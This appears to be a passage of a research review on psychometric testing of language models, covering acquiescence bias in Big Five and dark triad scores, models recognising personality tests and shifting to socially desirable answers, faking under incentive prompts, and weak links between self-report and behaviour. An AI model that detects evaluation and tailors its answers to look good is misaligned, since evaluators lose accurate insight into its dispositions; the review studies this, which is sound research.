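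The human data also miss the fit thresholds, so the language models' poor fit is less decisive than it looks. When each trait was tested separately with a single factor, GPT-4's fit was about as good as that of people (a CFI of 0.74–0.78 against 0.79). The results differed more clearly when the researchers split each trait into three parts and added a factor for agree bias (the tendency to agree). The human data then fitted acceptably or nearly so, but the analysis did not converge for any language model. The small sample, a hundred questionnaires for a test with 60 statements, may have contributed to that failure. The evidence for agree bias is stronger because it doesn't depend on a factor model.

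### A test of 244 models

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, have since tested far more models. They assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning whether the statements suit what they are supposed to describe. Statements written for people were not valid enough, though versions adapted for language models could be. They gave the best of the five to 244 models from 49 families.

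Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. This suggests that a ranking of models by trait score will mostly separate models that are nearly the same. Two particular models could still have a real difference, and averaging many answers would make it easier to detect by removing much of the other variation.

The five factors also failed to appear, because four of them collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two traits that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so if a reasoning-trained model scores lower than its chat counterpart on those four traits, the result is close to a single finding.

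Earlier in the year, the same group's *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models' test responses with six defining characteristics of personality and found that none was fully met. That objection is about what "personality" should mean. The 244-model study is more useful for interpreting scores, because its results would be a problem even under a much looser definition.

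### Separating the trait from response bias

Meyer and colleagues estimated how much of the difference between models comes from response bias. They gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models in their default state, presenting each statement in a new conversation. They treated each model as one respondent and compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire.

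They model a rating *x* on a scale with midpoint *m* as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here θ is the trait, *b* is the response bias, and *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A positive *b* is a tendency to agree and a negative *b* a tendency to disagree. Let F be a respondent's average rating of the forward-keyed statements, and R the average rating of the reverse-keyed ones before recoding. With enough statements the noise averages out, which leaves

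F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a five-point scale, Sühr and colleagues' measure of agree bias is F − (6 − R), which is twice this *b*. Their values of 0.6 and 1.5 therefore correspond to *b* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.75.

The same equations predict how F and R should be related across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, F and R will rise together. Assuming that trait and bias vary independently, the correlation ρ is

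ρ = (variance of bias − variance of trait) / (variance of bias + variance of trait)

so the share of the variance that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. The table gives the correlations. Five models answered every statement with the same number, and the middle column leaves them out.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
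| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the share due to bias is 84% (1.68/2) in the models and 9% (0.18/2) in people. Across the five traits, it is 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people. Removing the five constant responders lowers the range for models to about 78–87%, so the result doesn't depend on them.

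Negation doesn't explain it either. Leaving out the many reverse-keyed statements that contain a "not", which language models often handle badly, changed the correlations by no more than 0.08.

The team then added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, bringing the total to 29 instruments. Some had no reverse-keyed items, and others had equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. In the models, the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent an instrument looked (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). Where nearly all the items were forward-keyed, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero. The pattern held in all ten prompting conditions, which varied the order of the answer options, the conversation history and the method of extracting the answer.

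The SD3 was not among the 29 instruments, but its Machiavellianism scale, which has nine statements and none reverse-keyed, is of the type that did worst. An average correlation of 0.61 between items would give such a scale an alpha of 0.93. Response bias alone could produce that alpha, but a researcher could easily take it as proof of a coherent trait.

The bias doesn't always favour agreement. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, and each model's bias was fairly stable within one type of questionnaire. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a preference for the word "no". He rephrased choices about English legal texts as yes-or-no questions, and all five models chose the second option 31% to 203% more often once it was worded as "no". Four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether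 they disagreed, where "no" implies agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. These were not personality questions, but the results show that we can't correct every model's scores by assuming that it tends to agree.

### A score that falls while the trait estimate rises

In a hypothetical example, a chat model and a reasoning-trained model differ mainly in response bias. Each rates eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed statements on a five-point scale. The score is the average rating after the reverse-keyed ratings are recoded, (8F + 2(6 − R))/10, where F and R are the mean raw ratings of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements.

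| | F | R | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.96 |
| Reasoning-trained model | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 3.76 |

The reasoning-trained model's bias toward agreeing with questionnaire items, regardless of their content, is 0.5 lower than its chat predecessor's, while its trait estimate is 0.1 higher. The score is the trait estimate plus 0.6 times the bias, so the lower bias reduces the score by 0.30, and the score falls by 0.20 overall. A study that published only the scores would report a drop in the trait, even though the trait estimate rose.

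BFI-44 openness has exactly this structure. The problem is worse for the Machiavellianism scale, which has no reverse-keyed statements, so its score is F. In the example, that score would fall from 4.2 to 3.8, and nobody could separate the trait from the bias.

The next table shows how far each score would fall if the bias fell by 0.5 and the trait stayed the same.

| Scale | Fall in score |
|---|---|
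| Machiavellianism | 0.50 |
| Openness | 0.30 |
| Psychopathy | 0.28 |
| Narcissism | 0.17 |
| Extraversion, neuroticism | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness | 0.06 |

Anyone who finds this pattern in a reasoning-trained model should suspect response bias before concluding that the training made the model less manipulative.

The best available correction for the scores from Han and colleagues is to subtract each model's average. The BFI-44 would allow a better correction if researchers published F and R for each trait.

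### How far the result reaches

The 81–90% is the share of the differences between models that is due to bias, and it would be high even with ordinary amounts of bias if all the models had nearly the same traits. Suppose that in people the standard deviation is 0.6 for the trait and 0.2 for the bias. Bias then accounts for 0.04/(0.36 + 0.04), or 10% of the variance. If the bias varies just as much among models but their traits have a standard deviation of only 0.1, its share is 0.04/(0.01 + 0.04), or 80%. The same questionnaire could still measure the trait well among models that differed more.

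Developers train assistants towards similar behaviour, so similar traits are plausible. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect or imagination, and that their scores varied less than people's. Zierahn and colleagues also found low variance between the 244 models they tested, which is consistent with the models having similar traits.

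Meyer and colleagues' data only partly support the idea. Their trait estimates cluster, but near the midpoint of the scale for every trait. Equally agreeable and emotionally stable assistants should cluster well above the midpoint on agreeableness and below it on neuroticism. Clustering at the midpoint is expected from models that ignore the content of the statements, since equal values of F and R always give a trait estimate of exactly *m*. Many of the open-weight models in the sample are small, and some of them probably answer this way.

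The proprietary models' median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was roughly double it on openness and extraversion. For these models, similar traits may explain a good part of the high bias share. In a fairer comparison that removes individual response noise, both open-weight and proprietary models still showed more bias than the average person. With only ten proprietary models, it is hard to conclude more.

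Another limit is that the open-weight models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, which leaves out large reasoning models such as Qwen3-235B-A22B. Within that range, bigger models had slightly less bias, but the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25) and none was statistically significant. These results don't establish whether the bias disappears in the largest models or stays at 80–90%.

Most importantly for this report, Meyer and colleagues did not analyse matched chat and reasoning-trained models. They ran the proprietary models on the IPIP-NEO-300 with and without reasoning, but the main article does not compare the results. Such a comparison would show whether writing out the reasoning changes bias, and with it the score. Like any comparison of modes, it could not isolate the effect of reasoning reinforcement learning.

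The equations leave out other response styles, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. One of these, a tendency to give neutral answers, could matter a lot for reasoning-trained models. Suppose a chat model has an F of 4.2 and an R of 2.2, for a trait estimate of 4.0. A reasoning-trained model gives the same answers to three quarters of the statements, but treats the rest as not applicable to software and rates them 3. Its F is 3.9 and its R is 2.4, so the trait estimate falls to 3.75 while the bias hardly changes. The correction would show a quarter-point drop in the trait, when the model had only given neutral answers more often. Researchers could check for this by counting how many statements each model rates 3.

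The correction also does not remove social desirability bias. A model that favors socially desirable answers will agree with flattering statements and reject unflattering ones, just as a model with good traits would.

### Better ways to measure

The simplest remedy is a balanced questionnaire, with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements, so that a constant bias cancels out of the score. The BFI-44 scales for conscientiousness and agreeableness are already nearly balanced, so their scores are the safest of the five to compare. Writing new reverse-keyed statements takes work, and the new statements may not measure quite the same thing. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the direction of the answer scale for half the statements instead, but nobody has tested whether this works.

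Balancing a questionnaire removes the bias, but the resulting scores may still not measure a trait. On the balanced questionnaires in their study, the models' answers to different items were almost uncorrelated. A researcher who balances the SD3 may find no difference between the models that can reasonably be called Machiavellianism.

Forced-choice tests avoid the agreement scale. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) pairs statements about different traits that are about equally desirable, and asks for a graded preference between them. A model can't agree with both, so a general tendency to agree has no effect. The model could still prefer whichever statement comes first. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found a related weakness in tests of sexism, racism and morality. Across 17 models, reliability held up under small changes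 of wording but dropped significantly when the answer options changed order. A forced-choice test should therefore present each pair in both orders.

Researchers can also keep the existing questionnaires and estimate the bias separately for each model. This requires nothing extra on scales with enough reverse-keyed statements. On BFI-44 openness, however, R depends on only two ratings. If individual ratings deviate from the equation with a standard deviation of 0.8, the trait estimate has a standard error of about 0.32, far too large to detect the difference of 0.1 in the invented example. The IPIP-NEO-300 has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed statements for neuroticism, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.10.

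To correct a model's Machiavellianism score for bias, a researcher would have to estimate the bias from the narcissism and psychopathy scales and subtract it. That is reasonable if a model's bias is similar throughout a questionnaire, as Meyer and colleagues found for the inventories they tested, but the researcher can't use the Machiavellianism ratings to check this.

A more ambitious approach looks inside the model. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measure traits from activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They prompt a model to show a trait strongly, to avoid it, or to answer neutrally, and average the activations in each condition. Call these averages *h*+, *h*− and *h*0. The line from *h*− to *h*+ gives the direction of the trait, and the position of the neutral condition along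 it is

c = (h0 − h−)·(h+ − h−) / |h+ − h−|²

where the dot is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. A value of 0 means that the neutral condition lies level with the trait-avoiding one, and 1 that it lies level with the trait-promoting one. GPT-4.1-mini rates the trait from 0 to 100 in the responses from the two extreme conditions, and the final score lies a fraction *c* of the way between those two ratings. If they are 10 and 90 and *c* is 0.6, the model scores 58.

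Measuring traits from activations gave much steadier results than questionnaires when the researchers changed the prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B's neuroticism, the standard deviation across ten sets of prompts was 18.1 with a 50-item questionnaire and 0.8 with activations. Some of this stability may come from averaging over many generated responses. The changes also differed, since the questionnaire versions reworded the same statements while the activation versions used different questions about the same trait.

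Llama-3-8B scored 62.5 on conscientiousness with the 50-item questionnaire, 77.7 with a 120-item one, 97.7 when GPT-4.1-mini rated its open-ended answers, and 86.6 when the score was calculated from its activations. These methods can't all be measuring the same quantity on the same scale. The activation-based score varies little, but that doesn't show it is more accurate than the others.

Using activations to compare a chat model with a reasoning-trained one would raise the invariance problem again. Each model has its own trait direction and its own two extremes, so a *c* of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in both. The researcher would also have to choose whether to average over the reasoning text, the final answer or both, whereas a chat model has only the answer. Ma and colleagues tested only three chat models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's internals,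 so outside researchers can't use it on OpenAI's o-series. DeepSeek and Qwen publish their weights, so researchers could apply it to V3 and R1 and check whether the results agree with the questionnaires.

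## Test recognition and socially desirable answers

Response bias pushes ratings in one direction regardless of a statement's content, but two other distortions depend on that content. A model may have learned the questionnaire from its training data, including which answers produce which score. It may also infer that it is being assessed and give the answers that look good. Current models have learned the popular questionnaires well, and their scores change readily when a prompt gives a reason to answer differently. It is less clear how much this happens in an ordinary test, or whether reasoning training makes it worse.

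### What models know about the BFI-44 and SD3

Questionnaires are easy to find in papers and online, so pretraining data probably include them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on the BFI-44, the SD3, a values questionnaire and a moral one. There were five tasks:

- reproduce a statement from its number in the questionnaire
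- fill in the most informative word of a statement after the researchers had masked it
- name the trait that a statement measures
- give the points that each answer option earns, with reverse-keying where it applies
- choose the option that earns a target score, which was the lowest, middle or highest possible

The first task revealed little, because many models paraphrased or refused. On the third, the models' average accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.98 for the BFI-44 and 0.96 for the SD3. But a model that wasn't trained on the BFI-44 could still link "Is talkative" to extraversion, and the study had no newly written statements for comparison. The masked words are better evidence of memory, because "reserved" would be very hard to guess from "I see myself as someone who is" and a blank. GPT-5 recovered 82% of the masked words in the BFI-44 and 62% in the SD3.

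The table gives calculated averages for each family. The target error is the average distance between the target and the score the model obtained.

| Models | Masked words recovered: BFI-44, SD3 | Target error: BFI-44, SD3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (five models) | 28%, 27% | 0.53, 0.81 |
| GPT-5 (three) | 53%, 46% | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Qwen3 (three) | 21%, 24% | 0.01, 0.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | 16%, 21% | 0.83, 0.57 |
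| GLM-4.5 (two) | 34%, 22% | 0.02, 0.00 |
| Gemini Flash (three) | 39%, 25% | 0.58, 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet (two) | 72%, 59% | 0.32, 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 (two) | 26%, 27% | 0.67, 0.47 |

Hitting a target score takes more than remembering the test's wording. The Claude models remembered the most words but often missed the target, while the Qwen3 models remembered about a fifth of the words and almost never missed. Reverse-keying is probably the difficult part. A model that ignored it would be off by 4 points on 16 of the BFI-44's 44 statements at two of the three targets, for an average error of 0.97 across all statements and targets.

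GPT-5, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, which had almost no error, are all reasoning-trained. The study did not include R1 or OpenAI's o-series, and it doesn't report whether any model reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason, but their errors on the BFI-44 were 0.43 and 0.32. If those two answered directly and the others reasoned first, that alone could explain the gap, since working backwards from a score to an answer takes only a small calculation. The models also differ in age, size and training data, so the result can't be attributed to reasoning reinforcement learning.

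The researchers told the models which score to aim for, so the result shows that a model could produce a chosen profile, but not that it does so when given the test without such instructions.

### Answers that shift as the test becomes recognisable

The best-known evidence of unprompted distortion predates reasoning-trained models. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a Big Five questionnaire of 100 statements. They varied the number of statements in each prompt and started a new conversation for every batch. GPT-4's scores changed as follows, on a scale from 1 to 5:

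| Trait | One statement per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction people generally consider desirable, by an average of 1.20 SDs, which would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. The shift persisted under paraphrasing, random ordering and changes in temperature. A tendency to agree can't fully explain it, because neuroticism fell while the other traits rose. It may explain part of the shift, though, since the shift fell to 0.54 SDs when the researchers reverse-coded every statement.

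Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift toward socially desirable answers to the models inferring that they are being evaluated. Given five random statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. Their strongest evidence is that GPT-4's answers also became more desirable when the prompt announced a Big Five survey and contained only one statement, so there were no earlier answers to stay consistent with. But the size of the shift varied among models that recognized the survey. When the number of statements per prompt rose from one to ten, GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.06 SDs, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Claude 3 Haiku's by 0.29.

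A less suspicious explanation also fits the table. GPT-4 may have treated an isolated statement as inapplicable to a language model and given a neutral rating, then begun to answer as a person would once the prompt looked like a questionnaire. With one statement per prompt, four of its five scores were within about 0.3 of the midpoint of 3. Answering as a person would move the scores away from 3, and for a model trained to be helpful and calm, they would move in the desirable direction too. Counting the ratings of 3 in each condition would help separate the two explanations.

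Later work supports the general finding but changes some of the details. Ye and colleagues' review describes a similar pattern for values, in which models' answers to direct questions leave out less desirable values, such as hedonism, that appear in their answers to indirect prompts. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model took the test as 50 invented characters with known traits, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression.

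On an ordinary rating scale, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, about as much as they do in people told to fake. When the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, so the distortion depends heavily on the answer format. In their 2024 experiment, Salecha and colleagues found more bias in larger and newer models, but size had no uniform effect within these three families. This study was not a replication of theirs, however, because its instructions told the models to fake.

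### Faking on the dark triad

A low dark triad score might also come from a wish to look good, or whatever plays that role in a model. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5. It used TRAIT instead of the SD3. TRAIT is a test for language models with about 1,000 everyday scenarios per trait. Each scenario has four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. The score is the percentage of high-trait choices, so a tendency to agree does not affect it.

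The baseline prompt told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Four other prompts described an assessment without saying how to answer. Two gave the model a reason to make a good impression: an application to work at a psychological treatment centre, and a court review before release from custody. The other two gave it a reason to look worse: an application for a leadership job that involved harming employees, and a forensic evaluation in which signs of impairment could lead to treatment instead of punishment. A follow-up experiment told the models outright to appear ruthless or severely impaired.

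| Prompt | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment-centre job | Lower in most models | Lower in all seven |
| Court review | Smaller falls, with a few slight rises | Mostly small falls, but higher in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
| Leadership job | Higher in most models | Mixed |
| Forensic evaluation | Mixed | Mixed |
| Leadership job, told to appear ruthless | Up by more than 70 percentage points in most models | Large rises in several models |
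| Forensic evaluation, told to appear impaired | Smaller but substantial rises | Smaller but substantial rises |

Popa and colleagues plot the falls under the first two prompts but do not tabulate them. They also report an index of direction, which can exaggerate small changes because it ignores unchanged answers. If 10 answers out of 1,000 changed from high to low and none changed the other way, the index would be −0.91, close to its minimum of −1, even though the score had fallen by only one percentage point.

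The rise of 70 points shows that the models can produce dark answers, so inability doesn't explain a low default score. It reveals little about their dispositions, because asking for a "ruthless strategic profile" is close to asking for Machiavellianism by name. Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when they had a reason to look good. These falls are more informative because they show that the models' default answers were not already as flattering as they could make them. Most baselines for psychopathy were near zero, which left no room to detect faking.

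Even the falls in scores may not be due to impression management. Treatment centre staff ought to respond to people kindly, so a model could choose gentler responses only because it has taken on the role. The baseline's promise of privacy is also typical of psychological tests, so models may recognise a test there too.

The study doesn't separate reasoning-trained models from chat models. DeepSeek-V3.2 can run with thinking on or off, and the paper doesn't say which setting it used.

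### Built-in checks on honesty and consistency

Some clinical questionnaires include scales for detecting such distortion. The MMPI-2 (Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory) has 567 true-or-false statements and several validity scales. VRIN measures contradictory answers to pairs of related statements, and TRIN measures indiscriminate "true" or "false" answers. The Lie scale detects claims to implausible virtue, and the Defensiveness scale detects subtler denials of problems. Other researchers use separate questionnaires for this purpose, such as the Marlowe-Crowne scale (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes several). The Marlowe-Crowne scale includes the statement "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", which might be true of a chatbot that apologises at the slightest correction.

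*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., 2025) gave the MMPI-2 to base models, chat models and two distilled versions of R1, each playing 100 short personas. The consistency checks worked well. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" to 96% of the statements, so the researchers excluded it. Models with a VRIN score above 80, the usual human limit, gave untrustworthy results, and reliability began to fall at scores above about 60. But a model that consistently gave socially desirable answers would pass both checks.

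The Lie and Defensiveness scales are meant to catch that case. Vasiliuk and colleagues scored them relative to other language models, so 50 is the average model's score and 10 points are one standard deviation. The scores therefore allow comparisons between models, but they can't show whether models look implausibly good by human standards, as 18 of the 22 models that Fedorinina and colleagues tested did on another Lie Scale.

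| Model | Lie | Defensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 51 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 58 | 57 |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B | 62 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 38 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 54 | 52 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 53 | 51 |

In six of the nine published pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version scored higher on both scales. The distilled R1 models differ much less from the chat models, by at most 4 points, though neither is an exact match for its counterpart in the table. This suggests that ordinary chat tuning affects these scales more than learning to imitate reasoning does. The results don't show the effect of reasoning reinforcement learning, because the distilled models weren't trained with it. The researchers also stopped each reply after three tokens, so the R1 models answered without reasoning.

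### Does thinking make the effect stronger?

A model that reasons before answering has more opportunity to notice that it is taking a test and consider how it should appear. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison. The researchers addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and gave them mostly clinical questionnaires, either one question per turn or all at once. When ChatGPT and Grok received a whole questionnaire, they often identified it and gave answers near the healthy end. Gemini often kept reporting symptoms even after identifying the questionnaire. As with Claude 3 in the 2024 experiment, recognising the test did not always lead to flattering answers.

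The researchers ran ChatGPT with different amounts of thinking. When they asked one question per turn, which made the test hard to recognise, the Extended Thinking mode gave less flattering answers than the Standard mode. It scored in the moderate range for anxiety, while Standard scored in the mild range. Extended Thinking also reached the maximum on a worry questionnaire, but it scored close to the minimum when it saw the whole questionnaire at once and the test was easy to recognise. These results would fit a model that, with more thinking, responds more strongly to whatever the situation seems to call for. They don't fit the idea that thinking makes every answer more flattering.

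The therapy setting limits how far this applies to ordinary personality tests. When the researchers changed only the therapist's manner, scores across ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini indicated moderate or severe anxiety in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and in none with a neutral one. ChatGPT's product modes may also use different weights, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of thinking. Khadangi and colleagues did include a Big Five questionnaire, and all three families scored comparatively low on neuroticism. This is strange for Gemini, which scored near the maximum for worry, a central part of neuroticism in people. Perhaps Gemini's answers followed a familiar profile for each questionnaire more than any general disposition.

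Reasoning texts could provide more direct evidence. For example, a model might write that a statement comes from the SD3 and that a helpful assistant ought to disagree with it. Researchers could count such passages and compare the ratings that follow them with ratings of the same statement after other texts. A better experiment would delete the passage and let the model continue, to see whether the rating changes. Both approaches would miss recognition that the model doesn't put in writing. The experiments on desirability and faking described above can't answer the question, because they recorded only ratings or choices.

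### Telling a changed disposition from better recognition

Suppose a reasoning-trained model scores 4.1 on agreeableness and its chat predecessor scores 3.8. The training may have changed how the model tends to answer, or the new model may recognise the test more often. As a simple model of the score,

score = D + r × b

where *D* is the score when the model doesn't recognise the test, *r* is how often it does, and *b* is how far recognition moves the score. In this invented example, the chat model has a *D* of 3.5, an *r* of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.6. A change in any one of the three can produce the 4.1.

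| Model | Disguised test (r = 0) | Ordinary test | Announced test (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Reasoning-trained, recognises the test more often (r = 1) | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Reasoning-trained, changed disposition (D = 3.8) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Reasoning-trained, reacts more strongly to recognition (b = 1.2) | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

The columns for the disguised and announced tests can distinguish these cases, which the ordinary test can't. If the gap between the models remains when the test is disguised, their dispositions differ. If the gap disappears both when the test is disguised and when the prompt announces it, the new model is only better at recognising tests. If the gap appears only when the prompt announces the test, the new model reacts more strongly to being told that it is taking a test.

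Neither model should recognize the disguised questions as a personality test. Researchers could check this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, where the questions come from, as Salecha and colleagues did. The questions also have to measure the same thing in both models, which is hard to establish.

The advice questions in *Value Portrait* come close to a disguised test, and as described earlier, R1 did not look better than V3 on them overall. Giving both models the BFI-44 with and without an announcement that it is a test would supply the other two conditions. To attribute a gap to reasoning reinforcement learning, researchers would need to run the same three tests on successive checkpoints of a single model, such as Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero.

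## Whether the scores predict behaviour

A trait score that predicts the respondent's behaviour has what psychologists call predictive validity, and it is useful even if nobody can say what the trait is. Four studies compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour, and all four found a weak match or none. They do not establish whether the match is better in reasoning-trained models. In economic games, reasoning models cooperated less than their chat counterparts, which their ratings of caring values would not have predicted.

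### Four comparisons of self-report and behaviour

Researchers usually measure predictive validity as the correlation between a score and some measure of behaviour. Noise in either one limits the result:

highest observable correlation = √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

A weak correlation between test scores and behaviour can come from a poor measure of behaviour. If the score has a reliability of 0.9 and the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect match between trait and behaviour would give a correlation of only 0.6. Small samples also make the correlation imprecise. With 25 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.2.

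The table describes the four studies, which include *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Models | Behaviour | Match with self-report | Reasoning-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Personality Illusion* | 12 | Card gambling, social bias, honesty, conformity | 24% of links between traits and tasks significant, 52% of those in the human direction | None |
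| Song and colleagues | 8 | Probability of giving particular answers to everyday questions | Average rank correlation of 0.26 with the BFI-44 | gpt-oss-20b and 120b |
| *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* | 17 | Reference letters, housing recommendations, advice | Negative or weakly positive | Some models can reason, but each correlation pools all models |
| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* | 25 | Answers to 20 everyday prompts, rated by people | Average correlation of 0.09 | Four, including R1 |

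*The Personality Illusion* compared models' scores on the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire with their behaviour in tasks that psychologists have linked to traits in people. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing gains from good cards against losses from bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with an opposing opinion from a user, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. They counted a trait and a task as aligned if the two were related in the same direction as in people. Alignment ranged from 45% to 62% across traits, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among individual models, only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, at 82%.

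The method makes a null result likely for individual models. Each model's percentages come from runs with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. If a model's traits were perfectly stable, its scores would vary between runs only by noise, and noise in a questionnaire can't predict noise in a separate card game. The model would then show alignment of about 50%, even if its average score described it accurately.

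The same study compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models' Big Five scores varied 40% less, and their self-regulation scores correlated with the Big Five much as they do in people. Tuning therefore made the self-reports look more like a person's. But only the tuned models did the behavioural tasks, so the study can't show whether tuning also brought self-reports closer to behaviour.

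Song and colleagues measured values in four such pairs, both with a questionnaire and in the models' everyday answers. Tuning changed the values on both measures, but in unrelated ways. The average similarity between the two sets of changes was −0.10, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relationship.

To measure behaviour, they took the questions and responses from *Value Portrait*. Instead of asking a model to rate each response, they calculated the probability that it would write that response. The score for a trait is

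score = average over scenarios of [average log P(response | scenario) over the responses linked to the trait]

A trait ranks high if the model is likely to give responses that people who score high on the trait identify with. The order of the five traits on the BFI-44 correlated at 0.77 with their order on the ten-item BFI-10, but at only 0.26 with their order in the everyday answers.

The correlations for single models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. Five traits have only 120 possible orders, and five of those correlate at 0.9 or more with any given order, so the chance that at least one of eight models would reach 0.9 by luck is about 29%. Qwen3-235B, the model that did best in *The Personality Illusion*, had the 0.90 correlation, but this fell to 0.05 when the researchers used the BFI-10.

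Human participants' questionnaire scores predicted which responses they rated as similar to their own thoughts, even when their data wasn't used to link responses to traits. This is a reason to expect some match in models too. But the participants rated the responses rather than writing them, so the human result links one self-report with another.

### Why the match is poor

One explanation is that models recognise what a questionnaire item measures. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given trait or value, the models' accuracy (F1) averaged 0.83 for the BFI-44 and 0.09 for the everyday responses. The researchers then rewrote the BFI-44 to hide the trait words, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The five traits explained 49% of the variation in the ratings before the rewrite and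 24% after it, so the trait words account for some of the consistency in models' answers.

However, a model that can identify the traits doesn't always give consistent ratings. gpt-oss-120b identified the traits almost perfectly (0.98), but the traits explained only 15% of the variation in its ratings, compared with the 9% expected from random trait labels.

Another possibility is that human trait words don't describe how models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested this with statements about model behaviour, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Each model answered 300 items 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 agree-or-disagree items gave five factors, all with an alpha of at least 0.93. Separately, 151 people rated a sample of the models' answers to ordinary prompts on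 the same five factors. The last column gives the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is roughly the highest correlation with the ratings that a perfect self-report could reach.

| Factor | Correlation between self-report and human ratings | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Deference (stays within the request) | −0.10 | 0.56 |
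| Guardedness (caution and refusal) | −0.14 | 0.79 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Guardedness provides the strongest evidence against self-report, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Self-reported verbosity agreed better with people's ratings, but it hardly predicted the number of words in a model's answers (a correlation of 0.12). With only 25 models, even the correlation of 0.40 has a confidence interval that includes zero.

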